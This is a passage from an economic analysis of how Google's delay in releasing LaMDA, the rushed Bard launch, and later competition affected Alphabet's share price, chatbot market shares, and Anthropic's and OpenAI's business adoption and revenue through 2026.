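As a rough estimate, subtracting $500 million from the $2.7 billion total for the license, the other staff and the pay Google would have owed the two men if they had stayed leaves $2.2 billion as the price of bringing them back. There is strong evidence that the hold drove them out, since they told colleagues so at the time, but founding a startup was tempting for any well-known AI researcher in 2021. If there was a two in three chance that they would otherwise have stayed, the hold accounts for about $1.5 billion. Other reasonable guesses would give figures from about $1 billion to $2 billion, which is roughly what Alphabet now takes in each day.

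The larger loss may be the nearly three years Shazeer spent working elsewhere while Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. Nobody can estimate that loss with any confidence, but it is unlikely to be small if Google was willing to pay billions to bring him back.

The lawsuits against Character.AI also show some of the risk Google avoided by holding back LaMDA. Families in several US states sued over harm to teenagers who had used Character.AI's chatbots, including a boy who died by suicide, and Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026. The same developers had released that product outside Google's reviews. Had Google released a similar product to hundreds of millions of Assistant users in 2021, it would have faced the same risk on a much larger scale.

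### Code red

By December 2022, Google's leaders had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*, they turned to cofounders Sergey Brin and Larry Page for help and told one of the company's AI teams to prioritize a response to ChatGPT.

On Monday, February 6, 2023, Pichai announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported that selected testers would get it first and the public "in the coming weeks". The next day, Microsoft was due to present a version of its Bing search engine that used ChatGPT's technology. Google had already planned an event in Paris for Wednesday, originally about regional search features, and used it to give the public another look at Bard.

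Just before the Paris event, Reuters pointed out a mistake in an advertisement for Bard. Asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope one could share with a nine-year-old, Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A European Southern Observatory telescope had taken the first such pictures in 2004. More than a million people had viewed the advertisement on Twitter by the time Coulter and Bensinger reported the fall in Alphabet's share price (*Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*).

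Alphabet's shares fell 7.7% that Wednesday, erasing more than $100 billion of market value, according to Time. They fell as much as another 5.1% on Thursday, and South China Morning Post's *Alphabet’s US$100 billion stock swoon shows AI stakes are rising* put the total loss at about $170 billion.

One Google employee wrote that the launch of Bard had been "rushed, botched, and myopic", and another wrote that a panicked release had "validated the market's fear about us", according to TechYes' *Google rushed bard announcement report*.

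### What the $100 billion fall measured

As an event study, the Bard episode looks cleaner than most. Alphabet's shares had traded for years, so investors knew how they normally moved, and an ordinary daily market swing would explain only a point or two of the 7.7% fall. But within three days, investors learned that Bard had made a mistake, that Google had no date for putting it into search, and that Microsoft had already released a rival search product.

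The mistake alone can't have been worth $100 billion. Everyone who followed the subject knew that chatbots made things up, and Dean had joked about it in December. *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* (2023) documented factual errors in Microsoft's demonstration of the new Bing too, yet Microsoft's shares rose 4.2% on the day of the demonstration. The comparison is imperfect because Bing's errors drew much less scrutiny and Microsoft had far less to lose in search. Still, the telescope answer probably mattered to investors mainly as a sign that Google had hurried.

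Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value on Wednesday, the day after Microsoft's event. If investors had been reacting only to Microsoft's entry into search, they should have sold on Tuesday. On Wednesday they learned how Google would respond, and Google gave no details in its Paris presentation of how or when Bard would become part of its main search product. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, said Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into search and that its scramble to catch up had led to the embarrassing mistake.

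The best explanation for the fall is that investors worried about Google's lateness, which Microsoft had just made dangerous. The shares fell further on Thursday, when the mistake was already old news, which fits this explanation. But King Lip, chief strategist at a firm that owned shares in both companies, thought the worries might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google as a search engine.

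Alphabet's 7.7% fall erased $100 billion, which implies that the company was worth about $1.3 trillion beforehand. If search accounted for, to take an invented figure, $1 trillion of this, the fall would be about right for investors who now thought Google was ten percentage points more likely to lose its entire search business, or twenty points more likely to lose half of it. Those are very large shifts for one day, over a chatbot that the public could not yet use. A week earlier, Alphabet's shares had fallen only 2.8% the day after its earnings missed forecasts. Matt Maley, a strategist at Miller Tabak, took the contrast to mean that people were not "even looking at the fundamentals".

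Part of the loss came from rushing Bard's launch rather than from holding LaMDA back. If Google had waited another month to show a well-tested product, it would have looked late but not careless. The fall in the share price combines both effects, so it doesn't show how large each was. Alphabet's shares had risen 15% in the first weeks of 2023, so even after Wednesday's fall they were about 6% up on the year.

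### The overruled risk evaluation

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. According to the report, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, called a meeting of the group responsible for upholding the company's AI principles in December 2022, soon after the code red. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. Gennai told the group that child safety would still need a score of 100%, but that 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

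Google asked employees to test Bard before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

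In March, members of Gennai's team concluded in a risk evaluation that Bard might cause harm and should not be released yet. Gennai overruled them, Bloomberg's sources said. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterward and called it an "experiment". Workers told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had decided the public might forgive a product's faults if it was labeled that way.

Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. By her account, she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. In both accounts, reviewers advised against the launch and people with commercial responsibilities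 decided to go ahead.

If Google had listened to its reviewers and delayed Bard by two months, it would have deferred almost no revenue. Bard was free, and Mollman (2023) reported that Pichai's staff were telling employees in early March that it wasn't a search product. Any loss would have come from people who took up ChatGPT in the meantime and never tried Bard. The delay would have added to ChatGPT's lead, which Google had no quick way of closing. But Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini, had reached a billion users by October 2026, so the damage from a slightly later start would hardly have been permanent.

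The cost of delay is easier to judge now than it was in March 2023. Google had just lost $170 billion of market value in two days because investors suspected it was behind, and its leaders must have thought another postponement would confirm that suspicion. Some in the company also believed, reasonably, that a new technology improves faster once the public can use it and complain. But Google could have collected complaints from the selected testers it already had.

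The case is a clear example of an AI company overriding a safety warning under competitive pressure. Google's leaders felt that pressure because they feared, rightly or not, for the company's search business.

### Search revenue after ChatGPT

Google's search revenue was growing at only 4% a year when ChatGPT appeared, and it has grown much faster since. It was $49.4 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to Axios' *Amid AI spending surge, Alphabet delivers on core products* (2024), and over $56 billion a year later, up 15%, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. By the third quarter of 2026 it had reached $63.35 billion, a rise of 28% in two years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Advertisers were cutting their spending when growth was 4%, so that baseline makes the later growth look better than it should, but these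 figures show no sign of the collapse that investors feared in February 2023.

Google's own AI probably contributed to the growth in search. Search revenue rose 17% in the second quarter of 2026, and Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, attributed the momentum in search to people using its AI features. We therefore can't tell from these figures what would have happened if Google had kept withholding its chatbot technology for years, but they do show that being a few months behind ChatGPT did not destroy the search business.

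Google may still have lost searches without this showing in its accounts, for example when someone asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead. But Pichai said in October 2026 that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years. That is hard to reconcile with a large shift away from Google, though its AI features may lead people to ask several questions where they used to ask one.

Investors became nervous about search again in the fall of 2026. Alphabet's shares fell 12% on October 29, the biggest one-day drop since the company went public 22 years earlier, according to Marketplace's *Here's why Alphabet stock plummeted today* (2026). The company lost nearly $500 billion in market value, about five times as much as in the Bard drop.

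| | February 8, 2023 | October 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Alphabet's shares | 7.7% | 12% |
| Market value lost | more than $100 billion | nearly $500 billion |
| Latest growth in search revenue | falling behind, after advertisers cut spending | 12%, down from 17% a quarter earlier |
| What worried investors | Google's slow answer to ChatGPT and Bing | AI spending, slower growth in search advertising, competition from chatbots |

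The results behind the second fall were decent. Total revenue rose 25% to $127.58 billion, only about 0.3% below what analysts expected, according to Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*. Profit per share was $2.12 against an expected $3.01 or so, and a loss on Alphabet's investments in other companies explained 55 cents of that gap. Search advertising was more worrying. Its growth had slowed from 17% to 12%, and *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) found that paid clicks had risen 8% in the quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors said investors needed search to be speeding up because the market was worried about AI eating into Google's core business.

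Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, blamed the fall in Alphabet's shares on fears about AI spending. Marketplace pointed to advertising, and TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) pointed to Google's trouble making money from AI search. If TechSpot is right, Google's executives were right in 2021 to suspect that a chatbot would earn less than a page of links. In that case, releasing LaMDA earlier would have caused the problem sooner, and part of what Google gave up by waiting was a product that would have made its best business less profitable.

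Google's decision to hold back LaMDA can't have contributed much to the October fall, because Google had been selling AI products for more than three years by then. At the end of that day, Alphabet was still worth roughly $3.5 trillion, about 2.7 times its value before the Bard mistake. Investors who sold in February 2023 because they thought Google was too late missed a large gain.

The hold did cost Google something in the new market for chatbots, where OpenAI got the head start that LaMDA might have given Google.

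## Chatbot users after early and late launches

Google launched Bard, now called Gemini, in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. Anthropic, which had kept its first Claude for research, did not offer consumers an app until that July. Meta launched Meta AI in September, and xAI launched Grok in November. ChatGPT still has the most users four years after its launch, but Gemini and Claude have gained a lot of ground since 2025, and some chatbots that launched early have very few users. Executives can cite ChatGPT's lead as proof that whoever launches late stays behind, but these other cases weaken that argument.

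### How many people use each chatbot

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users within a year of its launch, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, but most of its growth came later. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) reports that it had under 400 million weekly users in January 2025 and nearly 800 million that August, a gain of about 50 million a month. OpenAI announced 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion that December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

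The table sets the companies' own counts beside estimates by Sensor Tower, an analytics firm that applies one method to every app.

| Chatbot | Opened to consumers | Company's latest count | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1.2 billion a week (December 2026) | 1.1 billion a month |
| Gemini | March 2023 | 1 billion a month (October 2026) | 662 million a month |
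| Claude | July 2023 | none published | 245 million a month |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | n/a |
| Grok | November 2023 | 117 million a month (March 2026) | n/a |

OpenAI's count is the strictest because it covers weekly users, which in any given week leaves out most people who open a chatbot only once a month. Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini in May 2026, over a third more than Sensor Tower estimated. Meta's count of one billion is the hardest to interpret because Meta AI is built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, and Epoch AI noted that some users may have triggered it once by accident. In Epoch AI's poll of Americans, Meta AI was far behind ChatGPT and Gemini, though WhatsApp is much more popular in other countries.

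### Visits, people and sessions

The most widely quoted market shares are based on visits to chatbot websites, as estimated by the analytics firm Similarweb. The January figures in the next table come from PPC Land, a marketing news site, except for Gemini's share in January 2025, which is from Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT traffic falls as Google’s Gemini gains ground, data shows* (2026). The February 2025 figures come from AIgazine (2026). The spring column combines figures from Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026), PPC Land (2026) and The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* (2026). The August figures come from a repost, 0dev's *Similarweb*.

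| Share of chatbot web visits | January 2025 | February 2025 | January 2026 | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 86.6% | 75.7% | 64.6% | 52.7% | 55.5% |
| Gemini | 5.7% | 5.7% | 22% | 27–28% | 25.6% |
| Claude | n/a | n/a | n/a | 8.9% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek | n/a | 8.5% | 3.3% | about 4% | n/a |
| Grok | n/a | n/a | 3.5% | about 3% | n/a |

ChatGPT's share fell by almost two fifths in the 16 months to May 2026. However, Similarweb found that its visits stayed roughly flat over the year to May 2026, while visits to all chatbot sites grew 70%.

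Web visit counts also exclude the use of Gemini inside Google Search and Google's office software, and of Grok inside the social network X, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. They also exclude copies of DeepSeek's publicly downloadable models that other companies run. *How people are using GenAI chatbots* (2026), an analysis for the OECD, notes that its web-based measure excludes phone apps and the AI summaries above Google's search results.

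Phone apps are the most serious omission. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* estimated that 83% of chatbot use worldwide happens in apps. With apps included, ChatGPT had about 89% of sessions in late 2025. By September 2026 it had just over 81%, or 61 billion of 76 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The later figure covers six chatbots and the earlier one five, so the decline may be smaller than it appears. Graphite's chief executive sells marketing services for AI search and so has an interest in making AI look big. The firm also could not check its app data against an independent source.

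ChatGPT looks much worse on measures that count people. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) found that ChatGPT's share of the combined web and app audience fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. In Epoch AI's poll, 35% of registered US voters had used ChatGPT in the past week and 24% had used Gemini.

These figures are compatible. Someone who opens ChatGPT five times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, and adds 35 sessions to ChatGPT's weekly total and one to Gemini's. Hundreds of millions of people have tried rival chatbots, but most of them still do most of their chatting with ChatGPT. User counts therefore overstate how far Gemini has caught up, at least for a lab that wants to sell advertising, which earns more when people return more often.

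### Early chatbots that stayed small

An early launch did not make Perplexity large. The chatbot, which is built for web search, came out in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT and before Bard. By spring 2026 it had less than 2% of chatbot web visits, and Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) found that its visits had fallen in most months since October 2025.

Microsoft is an even better test because its ChatGPT-based Bing came out six weeks before Bard, and its successor, Copilot, had default placement on hundreds of millions of computers through Windows and Office. Consumers still preferred ChatGPT, and Copilot also had less than 2% of web visits in spring 2026. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) reports that Copilot's US consumer app lost 84% of its daily users between March and July, from 1.1 million to 181,000, before Microsoft merged it with the business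 version.

Launching early helped OpenAI because ChatGPT, unlike Meta's earlier BlenderBot, was also good enough that people kept talking about it. By the time the alternatives arrived, "ChatGPT" had become the everyday word for this kind of software. The name is worth a lot, but its value can't be divided between launching early and being good, since neither alone would have created it.

### Gemini and Claude catch up

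In January 2025, nearly two years after Bard's launch, ChatGPT got about 15 visits for every visit to Gemini. The ratio fell to three to one a year later and to about two to one by August 2026. Gemini had 450 million monthly users in July 2025, according to BGR's *Code Red At OpenAI*. In October 2026 it had a billion, 350 million more than a year before, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

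Gemini's share of visits stayed small for two years and then quadrupled in one. That pattern is hard to explain by Google launching four months late, because the effect of a lost head start should be largest at the beginning and fade steadily. Similarweb dates the sharp rise to around September 2025, when Google built Gemini and AI Mode, a chatbot-like version of search, more deeply into its core product. The Decoder also pointed to Google's use of Android phones, including notifications that led people from searches into Gemini chats.

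Google already owned Android and Search when it launched Bard in 2023, but Bard was a poor product, and default placement does little for a product people try once and abandon, as Microsoft found. Android and Search could do more for Gemini in 2025, partly because Google promoted it more there and partly because it had become a much better chatbot.

An executive could reply that Bard was poor because Google was late. If Google had released LaMDA in 2021, two more years of user complaints might have helped it fix the model's faults sooner. This argument has some merit, and losing researchers while it held LaMDA back probably hurt Google too. If the argument is right, though, most of the damage came from the years Google went without a public product, and little from the four months when ChatGPT had no competitor from Google.

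Claude has no phone or search engine to bring it users. Visits to its website grew from 148 million in August 2025 to 950 million in August 2026, and Rijo reports that less than half a percent of its traffic came from advertising. Most of the growth came between January 2026, when the site had 203 million visits, and April, when it had 824 million. Monthly visits have hardly changed since May. According to Apptopia, Claude's share of daily chatbot app users in the US rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then fell to 14.4% in August.

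The share of Claude's new users still using the website six months after joining also rose, from 25% to 45%. This is evidence against the idea that consumers had settled on a chatbot by 2023. But Claude remains much smaller than ChatGPT. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30% for ChatGPT.

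### DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that few people outside the field had heard of, released a free reasoning model called R1 in January 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT launched. In February, DeepSeek's website received 8.5% of all chatbot visits, more than Gemini's, and ChatGPT's share was about 11 percentage points lower than in January.

Much of that fall probably came from growth in total visits. ChatGPT's share would have dropped from 86.6% to 75.7% with no change in its own visits if total visits had grown by about 14%, and visits to DeepSeek would account for two thirds of that growth. News of a free and surprisingly good model seems to have attracted people new to chatbots as well as curious ChatGPT users.

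A year later, DeepSeek had less than half of its share left. Its visits fell by less because the whole market had grown. With 70% growth in total visits, a 4% share in spring 2026 works out to about a fifth fewer visits than in February 2025. ChatGPT did not win back the share DeepSeek lost. Its share was 74% in August 2025, slightly lower than in February, while Gemini's had climbed to 13.3%. DeepSeek kept a large audience on phones. Sensor Tower found that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together took nearly 90% of time spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Many of DeepSeek's users are probably in China, where OpenAI and Google don't offer their chatbots.

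Meta reached a billion monthly users 20 months after launching Meta AI, faster than OpenAI or Google did, because it put the chatbot into apps that billions of people already used. Monthly US users of its separate app grew 435% in the year to May 2026, according to Salience (2026), a marketing agency that relayed Similarweb's estimates. In August the app passed Gemini's in daily US users, with 17.7% of the total against 17.2%. But Meta has had much more trouble keeping users than attracting them. The app's churn rate, the share of users who drop it, was 53%, and the average user spent far less time in it than in competing apps.

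Grok's share of the chatbot app market rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), while ChatGPT's fell from 69.1% to 45.3%. US downloads of Grok then declined every month until August, when xAI released Grok 4.6. That month, downloads rose 16.6% and daily users 1.9%, but the most active tenth of Grok's users spent less time in the app for the third month in a row. Apptopia saw no sign that ChatGPT users were trying Grok, although a few more Claude users were.

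This is a rough measure of what a lab loses with consumers by delaying a new model for a month, and it is small. Grok 4.6 is not an ideal example, because xAI promoted it mainly for long-running tasks that casual users rarely need, and the figures cover less than three weeks after its release on August 12. A model with an obvious new ability, such as making pictures, might attract many more people.

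### OpenAI's code red

In late 2025 OpenAI was in the position Google had been in three years earlier. Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November and put it into its products the same day. Gemini 3 outscored OpenAI's models on several important benchmarks. On December 1 Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, writing, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT", according to Fortune (2025).

Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. Teams held daily calls and some staff moved temporarily to the project, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. To make room, OpenAI delayed its plans for advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI therefore put off products that would have earned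 money in order to keep its users. The delay to advertising can't have been very long, because a Similarweb report on 2026 found ads in about 26% of ChatGPT's answers.

ChatGPT's growth had slowed before Gemini 3 came out. Between August and November 2025, its monthly users rose about 5% while Gemini's rose 30%, and visits to ChatGPT's website had been flat since September. Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) recalled that a year earlier, ChatGPT had been growing so fast that OpenAI complained of a shortage of computing power.

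After the code red memo, ChatGPT's average daily web visits fell from about 203 million to 158 million by early January 2026, a drop of 22%, while Gemini's held at between 55 million and 60 million. Students and office workers use chatbots less over Christmas, which must explain part of the drop, but Gemini had no such drop over the same holidays. ChatGPT's share of visits kept falling until May, five months after the memo, then recovered by about three percentage points over the summer.

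The weekly user numbers OpenAI announced for ChatGPT never fell, rising from about 800 million in August 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. At the earlier pace of 50 million a month, ChatGPT would have reached about 1.1 billion by then, some 200 million more. OpenAI had planned to reach a billion by the end of 2025, and at the end of July 2026 it was close but still short, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *ChatGPT штурмует отметку в 1 млрд пользователей в неделю*. It passed a billion in August and cited 1.2 billion in late September.

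Gemini can't have caused the whole shortfall. ChatGPT was running out of new people to reach in rich countries, where 30% of internet users were already using it weekly by mid-2025. The slowdown also began about three months before Gemini 3 was available. Competition may have caused a quarter to a half of the shortfall, or 50 to 100 million users, but this is a guess.

OpenAI's paying customers increased throughout, even though a rival had a better model for a few weeks and OpenAI's share of web visits fell by more than 20 points in a year. It had 35 million consumer subscribers in July 2025, more than 50 million in February 2026 and over 100 million paying users of all kinds in December. It might have gained even more otherwise, but the danger turned out to be much smaller than Altman suggested in his memo.

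### Why people stay, and why they try others

Most people use chatbots for things that many models do well. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of AI users had looked up information in the past week, 32% had asked for help with writing, and only 18% had used it for technical tasks. Few regularly used the slower reasoning modes, where the strongest models tend to show their advantage. An older model is usually good enough for finding a recipe or writing a polite email. This is probably the main reason chatbots lose so few consumers when they fall behind on benchmarks for a few months.

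Chatbot users also form strong habits. Of the four apps Similarweb compared, ChatGPT had the highest share of monthly users who opened it on a given day, and Claude was slightly ahead of Gemini. Many of ChatGPT's users have had it since 2022 or 2023, while most of Claude's arrived in 2026, so ChatGPT's users have had longer to get used to it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. OpenAI is not a neutral source, and long-standing users will look loyal partly because less loyal users have left.

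Stored memory could make switching harder, because a chatbot that remembers a user's job, children and allergies is more useful than one that doesn't. Altman's emphasis on personalization suggests that OpenAI thought so. But a user can type the important facts into a competitor in a few minutes, and it is unclear how much memory has kept users from switching so far.

Many consumers also use more than one chatbot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed 170 users of AI assistants and found that they used an average of 2.83 platforms. Of the 14 who had made Claude their main chatbot, 11 had come from ChatGPT. The sample leaned toward people who like technology, who are more likely than others to try new tools. The OECD analysis, which is on a much larger scale, likewise assumes that visitors to smaller chatbot sites almost always use ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude as well.

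Multihoming affects a newcomer differently from a lab that delays an upgrade. People can easily try a newcomer, as they did with DeepSeek, because they don't have to give up the chatbots they already use. But people who keep several chatbots still tend to have a favorite. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), a four-day diary study of ten people, found that they ranked their models, going to some before others. The study was too short to show whether the ranking changes when a lab releases a better model, and most participants were in their twenties and good with technology.

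Default placement works mainly on people who don't seek out a chatbot. Similarweb found that use of the AI summaries that appear automatically in Google's search results kept rising, while use of AI Mode, which people have to choose, leveled off and began to weaken. Default placement gives Google a big advantage that barely shows up in counts of chatbot visits.

### Apple's late Siri

Apple is an example of a company with excellent distribution that waited. In June 2024 it demonstrated a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would use a person's messages and calendar and act inside other apps, and it promoted the feature with that year's iPhones. In March 2025 it postponed the release because the software was not reliable enough. In January 2026, with the new Siri still unreleased, Apple announced that it would build future versions on Google's Gemini models.

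Apple's delay does not seem to have hurt its most important business, since iPhone revenue grew in its 2025 financial year. iPhone owners who wanted a chatbot could download one, and from December 2024 Siri could pass questions to ChatGPT, so Apple could offer a chatbot even though it had failed to build its own.

Apple's delay is weak evidence of what a lab loses by holding back a finished model. Apple's model was unfinished, and its problem was quality rather than safety. Apple had also promised the feature publicly, so some of the damage was to its reputation for keeping promises, which a lab avoids if it hasn't announced anything. Apple earns its money from phones, while a lab that depends on selling a chatbot has no such income to rely on. At most, Apple's case shows that a company can be two years late with an assistant and keep its customers if they are buying something else.

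### How long a late start lasted

Gemini's web visits give a rough estimate of how quickly a late entrant closes the gap. If we generously assume that Google would have matched ChatGPT's visits by launching at the same time, Gemini was missing 93% of its potential visits in January 2025, when it had 6.6% as many as ChatGPT. In August 2026 it had 46% as many and was missing 54%. At that rate the missing share halves about every two years, compared with every three months in the invented example used to illustrate the penalty formula. Gemini made no visible progress in its first two years.

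The disadvantage of starting late in consumer chatbots has lasted for years, even for one of the richest companies in the world, but it has not been permanent. Google and Anthropic both made most of their gains more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, through better products and, in Google's case, heavier promotion. Being first probably explains most of ChatGPT's lead in 2023. It explains much less of the lead that remains, because OpenAI has kept improving ChatGPT for four years while early rivals such as Copilot and Perplexity lost users.

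The two-year figure is a poor guide to the effect of holding back a release in 2026, because it describes companies that had to build an audience from nothing. A lab that postpones an upgrade for two months still has its app on people's phones, their old conversations and a model that can answer most of their questions. Google had none of these in chatbots when ChatGPT appeared.

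## Business customers and how quickly they switch

Companies and developers ought to be the first customers to leave a lab that falls behind. Many pay by usage, they can test which model does a job better, and they can often switch labs by changing a few lines of code. They also provide most of Anthropic's revenue.

### Which labs companies pay

The longest public record comes from Ramp, a US firm that issues corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses. Every month it calculates the share of its customers that paid each AI company. In the table below, the 2023 figure comes from VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*. The next three rows come from Ramp's posts *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Anthropic's breakout month* and *How did Anthropic do it?*. The April figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B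 adoption for the first time*, the July figures from Сизов (2026), *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, the September figures from SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), and the October figures from Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*.

| Share of Ramp's customers paying | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
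| Mid-2023 | under 1% | n/a | n/a |
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | n/a |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | n/a |
| July 2026 | almost 44% | almost 40% | n/a |
| September 2026 | 43.8% | 40.6% | n/a |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | n/a |

Anthropic went from almost no business customers to first place in under three years. Its share made its first big jump in March 2025, rising 3.6 points to 7%, the month after it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between October 2025 and April 2026 its share rose 20 points while OpenAI's fell 3.5, so most of Anthropic's new customers had not left OpenAI.

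The rise between April and July 2026 is probably exaggerated. Сизов gives May shares of 41% for Anthropic and 39% for OpenAI, which would mean OpenAI gained almost seven points in a month after hardly moving for half a year. Ramp more likely changed its sample or method. Anthropic led by about two points in either version of the data.

Ramp's index also has gaps. It records only whether a company pays, not how much, and its customers are mostly American and lean toward startups and technology firms. It leaves out companies that manage their expenses through a rival such as American Express. Google is probably stronger than its 4.7% suggests, because many businesses get Gemini free with Google's office software. Some purchases of Claude through a cloud company may also show up as payments to that company. Surveys give much higher numbers for AI use in general. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich,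 2026) compares Ramp's 55.9% for September with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI. Benaich and SaaStr's author, Jason Lemkin, are both venture capital investors with an interest in the growth of AI companies.

### Leaving one lab or adding another

In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were each losing about 4% of their business customers on Ramp per month. At that rate, a lab would lose about 39% of its customers in a year if none returned. But Ramp found no extra cancellations at OpenAI to match Anthropic's gains. About 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI, and the share of all businesses paying both had doubled in a year, from 8% to 16%.

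Ramp suggested that companies might be trying a second supplier before settling on one, but many were still paying two in October 2026. That month, 44.8% of companies paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Only 56.8% paid any AI company, so at least 28.6% must have paid both, equal to nearly two thirds of Anthropic's customers. Fradkin found multihoming, or using several suppliers at once, among apps in early 2025, and it is now normal among businesses too.

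A company that pays both labs can move most of its work from one to the other without cancelling anything. The cancellation rate doesn't count these moves, which are the kind of switching that matters most to a lab that charges by use. In *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, Ramp judged the cost of switching between the models to be minimal.

First-time buyers have no existing account to switch from. In February 2026 Anthropic won about 70% of the businesses that were buying AI for the first time and chose between it and OpenAI. OpenAI had been ahead in 2025. A lab that is behind when these companies first buy may have to win them over later, but they spend little. SaaStr reports that the median firm on Ramp spent $15.70 per employee in September 2026, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of $9,568. It calculates that one top firm with 100 employees spends as much as about 600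 median firms of the same size.

That top 1%, about 850 of the roughly 85,000 businesses in the sample, accounts for 80% of what Ramp's customers spend on OpenAI and Anthropic. Kharazian describes these firms as mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October, engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A lab's losses during a delay therefore depend mainly on a small number of programming-heavy companies, which are among the customers best equipped to change models.

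### Revenue at the two labs

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $87 million in January 2024, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*. It reached $1 billion at the end of 2024, $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $14 billion in February 2026, according to Rolfes (2026), *Anthropic*, a note from the data firm PitchBook. At the end of July 2026 it was $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month.

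Much less public information is available about OpenAI's finances because it filed its prospectus confidentially in June 2026. ChatGPT was bringing in $4 billion a year in late 2024, four times Anthropic's total revenue. Rolfes estimated OpenAI's annualized revenue at between $25 billion and $33 billion at the start of June 2026, so Anthropic had almost certainly passed OpenAI by July.

Anthropic's figures are somewhat inflated because, when Amazon or Google resells Claude, Anthropic counts everything the final customer pays, including the reseller's cut. Rolfes thought that removing that cut, along with sales to Amazon and Google themselves, could leave only half to three quarters of the headline number. For July, that would be roughly $35 billion to $48 billion, still above the estimate for OpenAI. But sales to Amazon and Google are real sales, so the full deduction is too large.

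### The slowdown in the third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter, according to the amended prospectus of November 2. This was slightly higher than the $16.8 billion first reported in October (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). Revenue had grown 144% in the second quarter, and was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

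The slowdown is less sharp in dollars. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $6.84 billion in the second quarter and $5.40 billion in the third, a difference of $1.44 billion. Several things happened at once, and some would have happened whatever its rivals did.

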